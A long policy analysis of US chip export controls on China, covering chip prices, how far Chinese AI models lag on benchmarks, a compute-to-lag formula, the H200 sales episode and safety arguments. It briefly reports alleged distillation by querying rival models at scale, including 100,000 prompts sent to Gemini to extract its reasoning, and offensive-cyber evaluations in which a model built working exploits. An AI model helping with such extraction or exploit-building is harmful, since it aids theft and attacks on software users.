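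The mismatch between supply and demand persisted after the change, as did the gap between small lots and large clusters. The surplus now consists mainly of chips that few people want, such as the 910B2. Limited budgets also still hold down what universities and small companies pay.

The discount in 2026 also seems to depend on when owners bought their chips. Many A100s and H100s were bought before or during the glut, so their owners can profit at a moderate rent. Someone who buys a B300 server in China today pays nearly twice the American price and needs a high rent to recover it. At April's rents, with the server always rented and no running costs, a Chinese owner would take about three years to recover the purchase price and an American owner just under two. The Chinese rent was somewhat higher, but not nearly enough to offset the server's higher price. That fits Wang's complaint that customers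 can't pay rents that keep up with chip prices.

### What prices can show about the controls

Some prices are much better evidence than the rent for an old eight-chip server. The most useful are prices for the same new chip in both countries, and prices before and after Washington changes the rules.

| Evidence | If the controls bind | If they do not | Found so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price of a new server | much higher in China | about the same | B300 server nearly twice as expensive in China in April 2026 |
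| Thousands of linked, recent chips for rent | few offers in China, or much higher rents | similar offers and rents | no single supplier for 1,024 H100s in July 2026, according to one provider |
| Rents after a stricter rule | rise in China, fall elsewhere | hardly change | B300 and GB300 contract rents down 10% in November, partly because of the rule |

So far, all three kinds of evidence suggest that the controls limit Chinese companies' access to new chips and large clusters. The purchase price is the most convincing evidence, because these companies would not pay almost double for a server if they could easily get one at the normal price. The price does not show how many more servers they would buy without the controls.

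The evidence on rents after a stricter rule so far covers only the Western side. If data centres abroad lose their large Chinese customers after the licence deadline in February 2027, Chinese rents for linked H200s and B300s should rise compared with rents elsewhere. If they do not, the customers may have kept their access, or the published counts may understate how many good chips China has.

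## How far Chinese models trail and what chips have to do with it

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models on general tests. In hacking, the leading open-weight model, also Chinese, was six to seven months behind in October. A US government evaluation in spring put another Chinese model eight months behind overall. The three-month gap is surprisingly small, given that five American companies own about five times as much computing power as all Chinese companies use, even counting smuggled and rented chips.

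### How researchers measure the lag

The lag is the time between a Western model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Researchers measure it by giving many models the same tests, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when a Western model first reached the Chinese model's score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, reached on 1 September. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro for download 64 days later, on 4 November. No open-weight model scored higher in the following month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, customers could already use the model through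 Moonshot's servers on 23 October, which would shorten the initial lag to 52 days.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so any single figure depends heavily on the date of measurement. At launch, K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, another combined score from Artificial Analysis. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, which could explain part of that change. The older Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, while its stronger successor scored 55 in October. Raschka used the Progress Index to avoid this problem.

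On Epoch AI's own general index, which merges the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. The average was three months and 7 points in October 2025. Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones, but in practice this is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, almost six months behind. However, a Chinese company could have a closed model better than K3.1 Pro.

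### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. It borrowed its method from school exams, where a statistician estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

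chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight, and converts θ to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

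The size of the gap varied greatly with the test:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | difficult science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public part | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
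| PortBench, non-public | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro nearly matched the American models on well-known public tests but fell far behind on the two that developers could not see in advance. It also did badly on the hacking test, although that test draws on public exercises. The mathematics scores do little to show which model is ahead, because every leading model scores close to 100%.

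CAISI has a stake in the result because its parent department writes the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the scores and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results.

### Hacking

In October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for the older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

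Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rivalled the American models on general benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink, recalling that only ten weeks earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. K3's results don't contradict his estimate, though, because they measured general performance rather than hacking.

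The British and American institutes then jointly tested K3's hacking ability and reported that it trailed the best American models by a wide margin (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, each model tried to exploit 41 security flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes call these results preliminary, and they switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do.

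Britain's AISI later found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That is a lag of about four months. It may overstate the gap in general skill, because China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

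The table lists the main estimates. The furniture assembly estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Ability | Model | Date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General, Epoch's index | average of the best open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
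| Five fields, US government | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Furniture assembly | best open-weight models | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch's index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking, British government | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, British government | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | about 4 months |

### What the measures miss

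Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it level with one that was eight months old. Moonshot's figures for K3 were similarly flattering. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. American companies also choose which scores to publish, so the fairest comparisons use tests that neither side has seen.

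The dates are also public release dates, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the true lag is longer than the gap between releases only if American labs hold their models back longer than Chinese labs do.

An average score can also hide how reliable a model is. *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a test of Moonshot's older Kimi K2 by the evaluator METR. K2 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months older than the November 2025 version of K2. The 80% figure matters more to a company that wants to leave a model working alone.

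A company needs only one running copy of a model to test it, but it needs enough chips to serve all its customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A lack of chips therefore limited how many customers Moonshot could serve just when its model was closest to the American ones. Publishing the weights helped, because other companies could then run K3 on their own chips.

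### The argument that the lag must grow

If a model's ability depends on computing power, and China's share of the world's computing power is falling, Chinese models should fall further behind. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap may already be widening. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines this argument and concludes that a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power probably cannot fully keep up.

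Labs with more computing power tend to build more capable models, though the relationship is loose. OpenAI and Google, which both have enormous computing power, developed the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. Labs also need computing power to test new ideas, and they use most of what they have on experiments. But Epoch points out that the best models are not always those trained with the most computing power, and it suspects that Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 and 4 inefficiently.

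China owns a small share of the world's AI chips, but it is less clear that its labs use such a small share. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese labs made up part of the difference by renting computing power abroad. In April 2026 Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese labs had not changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. The November rule on overseas data centres could bring the share of chips that Chinese labs use much closer to the share China owns in 2027.

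So far the lag has not clearly grown. It rose from three months to four on Epoch's general index but shrank on the British hacking tests. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. These are the strongest Chinese releases, so the figures understate how far behind Chinese labs usually are.

### Converting a chip deficit into months

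A simple formula gives the lag to expect from a chip shortage. It uses effective computing power, which is a lab's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A lab that doubles its chips and learns to train equally good models with half the calculation quadruples its effective computing power.

Suppose the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor g each year, and the follower always has 1/D as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, when g^L = D. Taking logarithms gives:

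lag in years = ln(deficit) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective computing power)

With twelvefold growth a year, a tenfold deficit gives a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 0.93 years, or 11 months. A lag of three months corresponds to a deficit of only 1.9-fold.

Twelvefold growth is only an illustration. The best current figure covers only hardware. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To reach twelvefold growth, methods would also have to become 4.8 times as efficient every year. Progress in methods is much harder to measure than chip sales, so the table shows three growth rates.

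| | 2.5-fold growth (hardware only) | Sixfold growth | Twelvefold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lag from a fivefold deficit | 21 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| Lag from a tenfold deficit | 30 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| Deficit that gives a 3-month lag | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Deficit that gives an 8-month lag | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

Whether the short lag needs a special explanation depends on which measurement is right. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year and China has about a fifth as much as its Western rivals, the formula gives a lag of eight months, which matches CAISI's result. If the lag is really three months, Chinese labs are getting 2.6 times as much out of their chips as the formula assumes, or more if effective computing power grows more slowly.

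The size of the computing deficit is uncertain because the race is between labs rather than countries, and Chinese labs differ in how much computing power they have. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax combined, but ByteDance is much better supplied than either start-up.

Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1 gives a rough check of the formula on one pair of models. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. At twelvefold growth a year, the formula predicts that a tenfold deficit causes a lag of 11 months. Raschka measured a lag of 130 days, which corresponds to a 2.4-fold deficit. If the guess about o1 is right, DeepSeek did about four times better than its computing power alone would suggest. This may be an unusually good case, because reasoning was a new method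 that gave large gains for little computing power.

The formula also shows why a falling Chinese share may not noticeably widen the lag for some time. At twelvefold growth a year, doubling the deficit adds 3.3 months. If the American advantage in chips grew by half each year, the lag would grow by about two months a year, which is less than the difference between existing measures of the lag. At a slower growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, doubling the deficit would add nine months.

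### Copying is cheaper than discovering

The formula assumes that both sides use equally efficient methods, but a follower can be more efficient because it doesn't have to repeat all the leader's failed experiments. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, several other labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

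The newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3* similarly describes K3 as the result of scaling up known methods well with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. R1, by contrast, came from DeepSeek quickly changing direction.

Copying doesn't eliminate the lag, because a lab still has to train its own model. If a new training run takes three months, a lab that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of its release would still be three months late. A lab can save time by improving a model it already has. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), so Moonshot did not have to repeat the pre-training, which may help explain how it got within two months of Fable 5.1. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on them than on their final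 training runs.

Open publication helps both sides, because each can read the other's papers. When Moonshot changed how a model's layers pass information to one another, its test model needed 20% less training compute for the same performance. At twelvefold growth a year, that saving gives a lab a lead of about one month, but only until rivals adopt the method. Chinese labs publish more of their methods than the leading American ones, so they probably give away more through papers than they gain. Researchers who change jobs also carry methods in both directions, though American labs can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

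### Distillation

Of the possible explanations, distillation most clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model's answers to train on. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a lab needs by a factor of several. If that factor is four, a tenfold deficit shrinks to 2.5-fold, and at twelvefold growth a year the lag falls from 11 months to about four and a half.

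R1 can be distilled into another model with only about 4 billion tokens of data. DeepSeek did this with smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a difficult mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. On science questions, the 32-billion model was further behind R1, at 62.1% against 71.5%. Distillation therefore transfers some abilities better than others, and works less well as the copy gets smaller.

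Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its Claude models' answers, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens that way. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same accusation against Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Google has complained that someone sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to work out how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. At 10,000 tokens per answer, those prompts would have produced about a billion tokens, a quarter of what was enough for R1.

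According to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot replied that K3 improved mainly because of the company's own new architecture, not because it copied existing models. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved the model after American companies had tightened their defences.

The reply doesn't settle the matter, because a lab can design a better architecture and also train on a rival's answers. Architecture mostly makes pre-training more efficient, while distillation helps most in post-training, the stage that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could also have collected answers before the defences improved. But K3's poor hacking results, which The Decoder reads as support for the accusations, are weak evidence, because a lab that had spent little effort on hacking would get the same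 results.

The accusers have an interest too, since they compete with these companies and want Washington to act. But even if all the accusations are true, distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models usually learn to reason across many kinds of task through large-scale reinforcement learning, and a lab needs its own chips for that. The best evidence will come as defences against distillation get stronger. One source partly blamed those defences for the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which is an early sign that they matter.

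### Uncounted chips and falling costs

Rented and smuggled chips explain another part of the difference. With only the chips that Chinese companies own and bought openly, the deficit is about thirteenfold, and the formula gives a lag of about a year at twelvefold annual growth. With all the chips they use, the deficit is fivefold and the lag is eight months. The extra chips shorten the predicted lag by more than four months, about as much as the entire lag on the general indexes. They may matter even more for labs that train abroad, such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

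The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling fast. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A Chinese lab can therefore reach last year's American level with far fewer chips than the American lab needed. But the leader also benefits, so this progress shortens the lag without reducing the deficit. In the formula, it is part of the growth rate.

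DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven CAISI tests. Across the seven, it cost between 53% less and 41% more. A customer who doesn't need the best model may prefer it however far it trails the leaders.

### When AI does the research

Chips may come to matter more as AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. Today a small lab can partly make up for a lack of chips with brilliant staff. If most researchers are AI models, their number also depends on chips, because every copy needs hardware to run on. A lab with ten times the computing power could then run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many researchers to plan them. As Epoch points out, the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

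A small difference in the pace of research would have a modest effect at first. If the leader's methods became 4.8 times as efficient each year and the follower's three times, the follower's deficit in effective computing power would grow by 60% a year, even with equal growth in chips. With effective computing power growing twelvefold a year, the lag would lengthen by a little over two months a year. The lag would grow faster if the leader's advantage in research speed increased, or if American labs kept their best models for internal use, where rivals could not query them for distillation.

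The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April Epoch judged that the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, in October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and found that the models could not yet replace its staff. Training new AI models was not among the tasks, and may be easier to automate because it has clearer measures of success.

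American progress sped up in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's general index, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 about ten weeks later. That 8-point rise is as large as the average gap between open-weight and closed models earlier in the year, when it represented four months of progress. AI-run research could have produced the jump, but so could a larger training run or a single good idea.

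Chinese labs can also use AI to do research. The Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek V4-Pro on Huawei's chips used an AI agent to speed up its code. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 per version. American models are therefore no longer the only ones that can do long stretches of expert technical work. Running AI researchers is inference, and Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H20 are better suited to inference than to training. But a lab has to take those chips away from its customers or its experiments, and Moonshot did not have enough even for its customers.

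If AI speeds up research everywhere, the lag in months could shrink while the difference in ability stayed the same. If effective computing power grew fiftyfold a year, a tenfold deficit would mean a lag of seven months instead of 11. Each month would bring much more progress, so a seven-month lag could be as serious a disadvantage then as an 11-month lag is now.

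## Whether withholding chips slows China or speeds its self-reliance

Export controls keep American chips from Chinese AI labs, but they also give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Supporters of the controls think the first effect matters more, while Nvidia emphasises the second. The two governments nearly tested this in 2026, when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 but Beijing rejected most of the chips.

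### The terms of the H200 sales

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. He wrote that Xi Jinping had "responded positively", according to AL24 News' *China stresses mutual-benefit cooperation after U.S. approves Nvidia H200 chip exports*. The offer also covered AMD's comparable MI325X, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

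The Bureau of Industry and Security published the details on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge each application on its merits for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 was well below both limits, but the B200 did not qualify because its score was about 36,000.

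An exporter had to certify that its Chinese sales would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. For any given chip, China could receive at most half the number that American users had. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from the shipments.

The rule eased only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip sent straight from there to China still faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the United States first, where they incurred a 25% tariff that Trump had ordered the day before (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). The chips probably had to take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

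### Beijing lets in a few

In January Beijing allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order some 400,000 H200s, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Hardly any arrived. By late April, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

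China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decided on each purchase separately. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August, though their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which lacks enough electricity to run them.

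About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne. If five companies had received that many, about 50,000 chips had entered the mainland through this route, a twelfth of the number waiting in Hong Kong.

Nvidia stopped its shipments later that month without explaining why or saying whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reported. With so many chips stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. It was also under political pressure at home. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, and on the day Nvidia announced the halt, it set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, but a consultant quoted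 by Kok and colleagues expects the company to become stricter about compliance.

### Why a country short of chips would refuse some

China's government kept the chips out even though the country was short of them and its companies wanted them. At the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne.

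One explanation for Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 is that it was, as the Council on Foreign Relations put it, "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. This fitted events at first, since Beijing restricted H20 purchases in the summer of 2025 and Washington offered the better H200 in December. But Beijing then restricted the H200 too. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but after almost a year it had not got them, and its companies had gone without hundreds of thousands of H200s.

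The wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains more of what Beijing did. In July The Information reported that officials would let companies buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favor Chinese chips for inference. The policy therefore let in Nvidia's chips for training, where Huawei had little to offer, and kept the rest of the market for Huawei.

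*Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, calls Beijing's refusal of foreign chips "a huge mistake". It says the policy protects Chinese chipmakers but hurts AI labs, which earn roughly a hundredth of what their American rivals do and lack the chips to serve more customers.

Beijing also had good reason to doubt that the supply would last, because Washington had reversed itself twice over the H20. Nvidia wanted Chinese customers to pay for H200s in advance with no refunds, which the state newspaper Global Times called unfair given how unpredictable American policy was. Nvidia's halt in November, whatever its cause, will have strengthened that doubt.

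### What Chinese officials and analysts say

China's leaders have openly made self-reliance a long-term aim. In April 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China's AI had to follow "the path of independent innovation" to withstand foreign pressure, according to Trivium. In the same speech he called for more international cooperation on computing power, data and talent, according to the official summary on Gov.cn.

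The Chinese government says very little about individual chips. When a reporter asked on 29 January whether China had approved the first H200 imports, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman referred him to "the relevant Chinese authorities", according to Longport. The ministry is much more outspoken about American restrictions. It called the November rule on overseas data centres economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

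Beijing was thus protesting the loss of American chips abroad while keeping them out at home. The two positions are compatible if its main objection is to Washington deciding what China may buy. A Global Times commentary, *US' conditional sales of H200 AI chips mirror China’s technological self-reliance* (2026), complains that approval of H200 exports is "entirely in US hands". It also argues that the controls spurred Chinese breakthroughs and that the H200 decision was an American admission that the controls had failed. A state newspaper has reason to say this whether or not it is true, because it makes the controls look pointless.

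Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has argued on both sides. In 2025 he urged Asian countries to stop using Nvidia's chips for AI and warned that their current approach could become "lethal", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs*. In January 2026, when Nvidia's H200 was on offer, he said that a "rational flow" of advanced computing resources helped to develop AI, as Asia Times reported. He added that China should keep making its own chips because Washington's policy changes made its intentions hard to judge, according to Wallstreetcn's *Wei Shaojun from the China Semiconductor Industry Association talks about NVIDIA H200* (2026). Beijing did something close to this, taking a few chips for urgent needs without coming to rely on them.

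### The case for selling

Nvidia's case rests largely on software. Chinese developers have little reason to give up its CUDA system while they can buy its chips. Without those chips they have to use Huawei's system, and every fault they find and every program they convert makes it more useful to the next customer. Their purchases of Huawei's chips also pay for the next generation.

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. The Trump administration adopted much of this reasoning. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the January rule, Kessler said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

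Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls give Huawei and Cambricon a protected market, which brings them more customers than subsidies alone could. He cites a scenario in which Chinese companies ship roughly 9 million accelerators a year by 2030. This figure is the number of chips, not their total computing power, and the scenario assumes that Chinese factories can make that many.

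Some of the learning that Nvidia warns about is already happening. DeepSeek has published code for running its models on Huawei's chips, and the Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek V4-Pro on those chips nearly tripled their utilisation. In September Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to China Money Network. It is unclear whether more Nvidia chips would have prevented any of this. Chinese officials were encouraging DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips by 2025, and could have done so no matter how many H200s were for sale.

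In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group partly agrees with Nvidia. It finds that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but doubts that new sales can reverse this, because Beijing does not want to depend on American technology. Stewart Baker, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion", according to MEXC's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock*.

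Nvidia also has an obvious commercial interest. By Huang's account, its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

### The case against selling

The Council on Foreign Relations and the think tank IFP reply that Huawei's sales are limited by shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity, not by a lack of customers. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a Chinese company that buys an H200 does not reduce Huawei's sales. Another company buys the Huawei chip it would have bought, so China ends up with both chips.

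The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own annual chip production could match until at least 2028 or 2029. If four companies split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, nearly three times as many as the largest data centre then in operation had. The Council also warned that Chinese cloud companies could use the chips to compete with American ones abroad.

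The January rule made sales on that scale almost impossible. China could receive only half as many H200s as American users, so three million for China would have required six million for the United States, about as many as all the AI chips Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. Beijing's restrictions then cut actual sales to at most a few per cent of the Council's scenario.

### Evidence that separates the two

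If imports replace Chinese chips, Huawei should get fewer orders and have spare factory capacity when Nvidia's chips become available. If imports add to the supply of Chinese chips instead, Huawei should keep selling everything it makes.

Huawei's backlog supports the second view, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have as much computing power as about eight months of Huawei's output. Buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, so even if every H200 had replaced Huawei chips of equal power, Huawei would still have had several months of orders left. This calculation is rough because some buyers in the queue may have ordered from several suppliers at once.

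SMIC's high factory utilisation is less useful evidence, because most of its capacity makes chips for other products. Some Chinese accelerators also don't sell easily, so imports could displace older models, such as the Ascend 910B2, even while Huawei sold out of new ones.

The H20 is a better test than the H200 because China imported about 1.5 million H20s. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's shipments still grew by more than half in 2025, though Huawei might have grown faster, or won over more software developers, without those imports.

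China was investing in chip self-reliance well before the AI chip controls of 2022. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, although Washington had restricted sales to Huawei by the second round. In 2024, after the controls, the fund raised 344 billion, a steeper increase than the one before. Beijing would probably have built up its chip industry without the controls, but they gave it a reason to spend more.

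Chinese chipmakers never faced unrestricted imports during the H200 episode, so it cannot show how such imports would affect that investment. Huawei and Cambricon could hardly have raised their prices in September 2026 if they had expected Beijing to release the chips in Hong Kong.

On this evidence, imports would mostly add to China's computing power over the next year or two. Nvidia's argument is more plausible in the longer term, once Chinese factories can meet more of the demand and developers have a real choice of software. But Beijing can restrict imports then too, so Washington cannot make China dependent on American chips just by offering them.

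### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some supporters of the controls also argue that a lead over China would let American labs develop powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the best-known version of this argument.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei was mainly concerned with who would lead in AI. He expected that building AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time. They might then make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

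In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei put more weight on caution. He argued that denying China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He expected regulation and industry standards to deal with the race among companies within democracies. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese labs, so it would also gain commercially from the policy.

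A lab has to put its computing power into faster research to keep its lead, so it cannot use the same months to be careful, which may require holding some of that research back.

American labs also compete with one another. Suppose a lab is eight months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If it spends three extra months on safety tests, it will still be five months ahead of China but two months behind the American rival. Export controls don't reduce this competition, so the argument works only with the regulation that Amodei also wants, or with an agreement among the labs.

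There was little sign of a slowdown in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 only about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. It may have tested both models thoroughly, but it was not using its lead over China to delay releases.

An American lead can improve safety even if no lab slows down. Once a Chinese open-weight model matches the hacking skills of an American closed one, anyone can download it, including criminals. Until then, software companies can use the closed model to find and repair their own weaknesses, and they have more time to do so if the controls lengthen the lag.

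The table uses the formula that relates computing power to lag to estimate how many months of the American lead the extra chips would remove, at three rates of yearly growth in effective computing power. It assumes that Chinese companies start with 2.8 million H100-equivalents, that each H200 adds one, and that American computing power stays the same.

| H200s admitted to China | Increase in China's computing power | Twelvefold growth | Sixfold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
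| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600,000, the Hong Kong stockpile | 21% | 0.9 months | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 million, the Council's scenario | 107% | 3.5 months | 4.9 months | 9.5 months |

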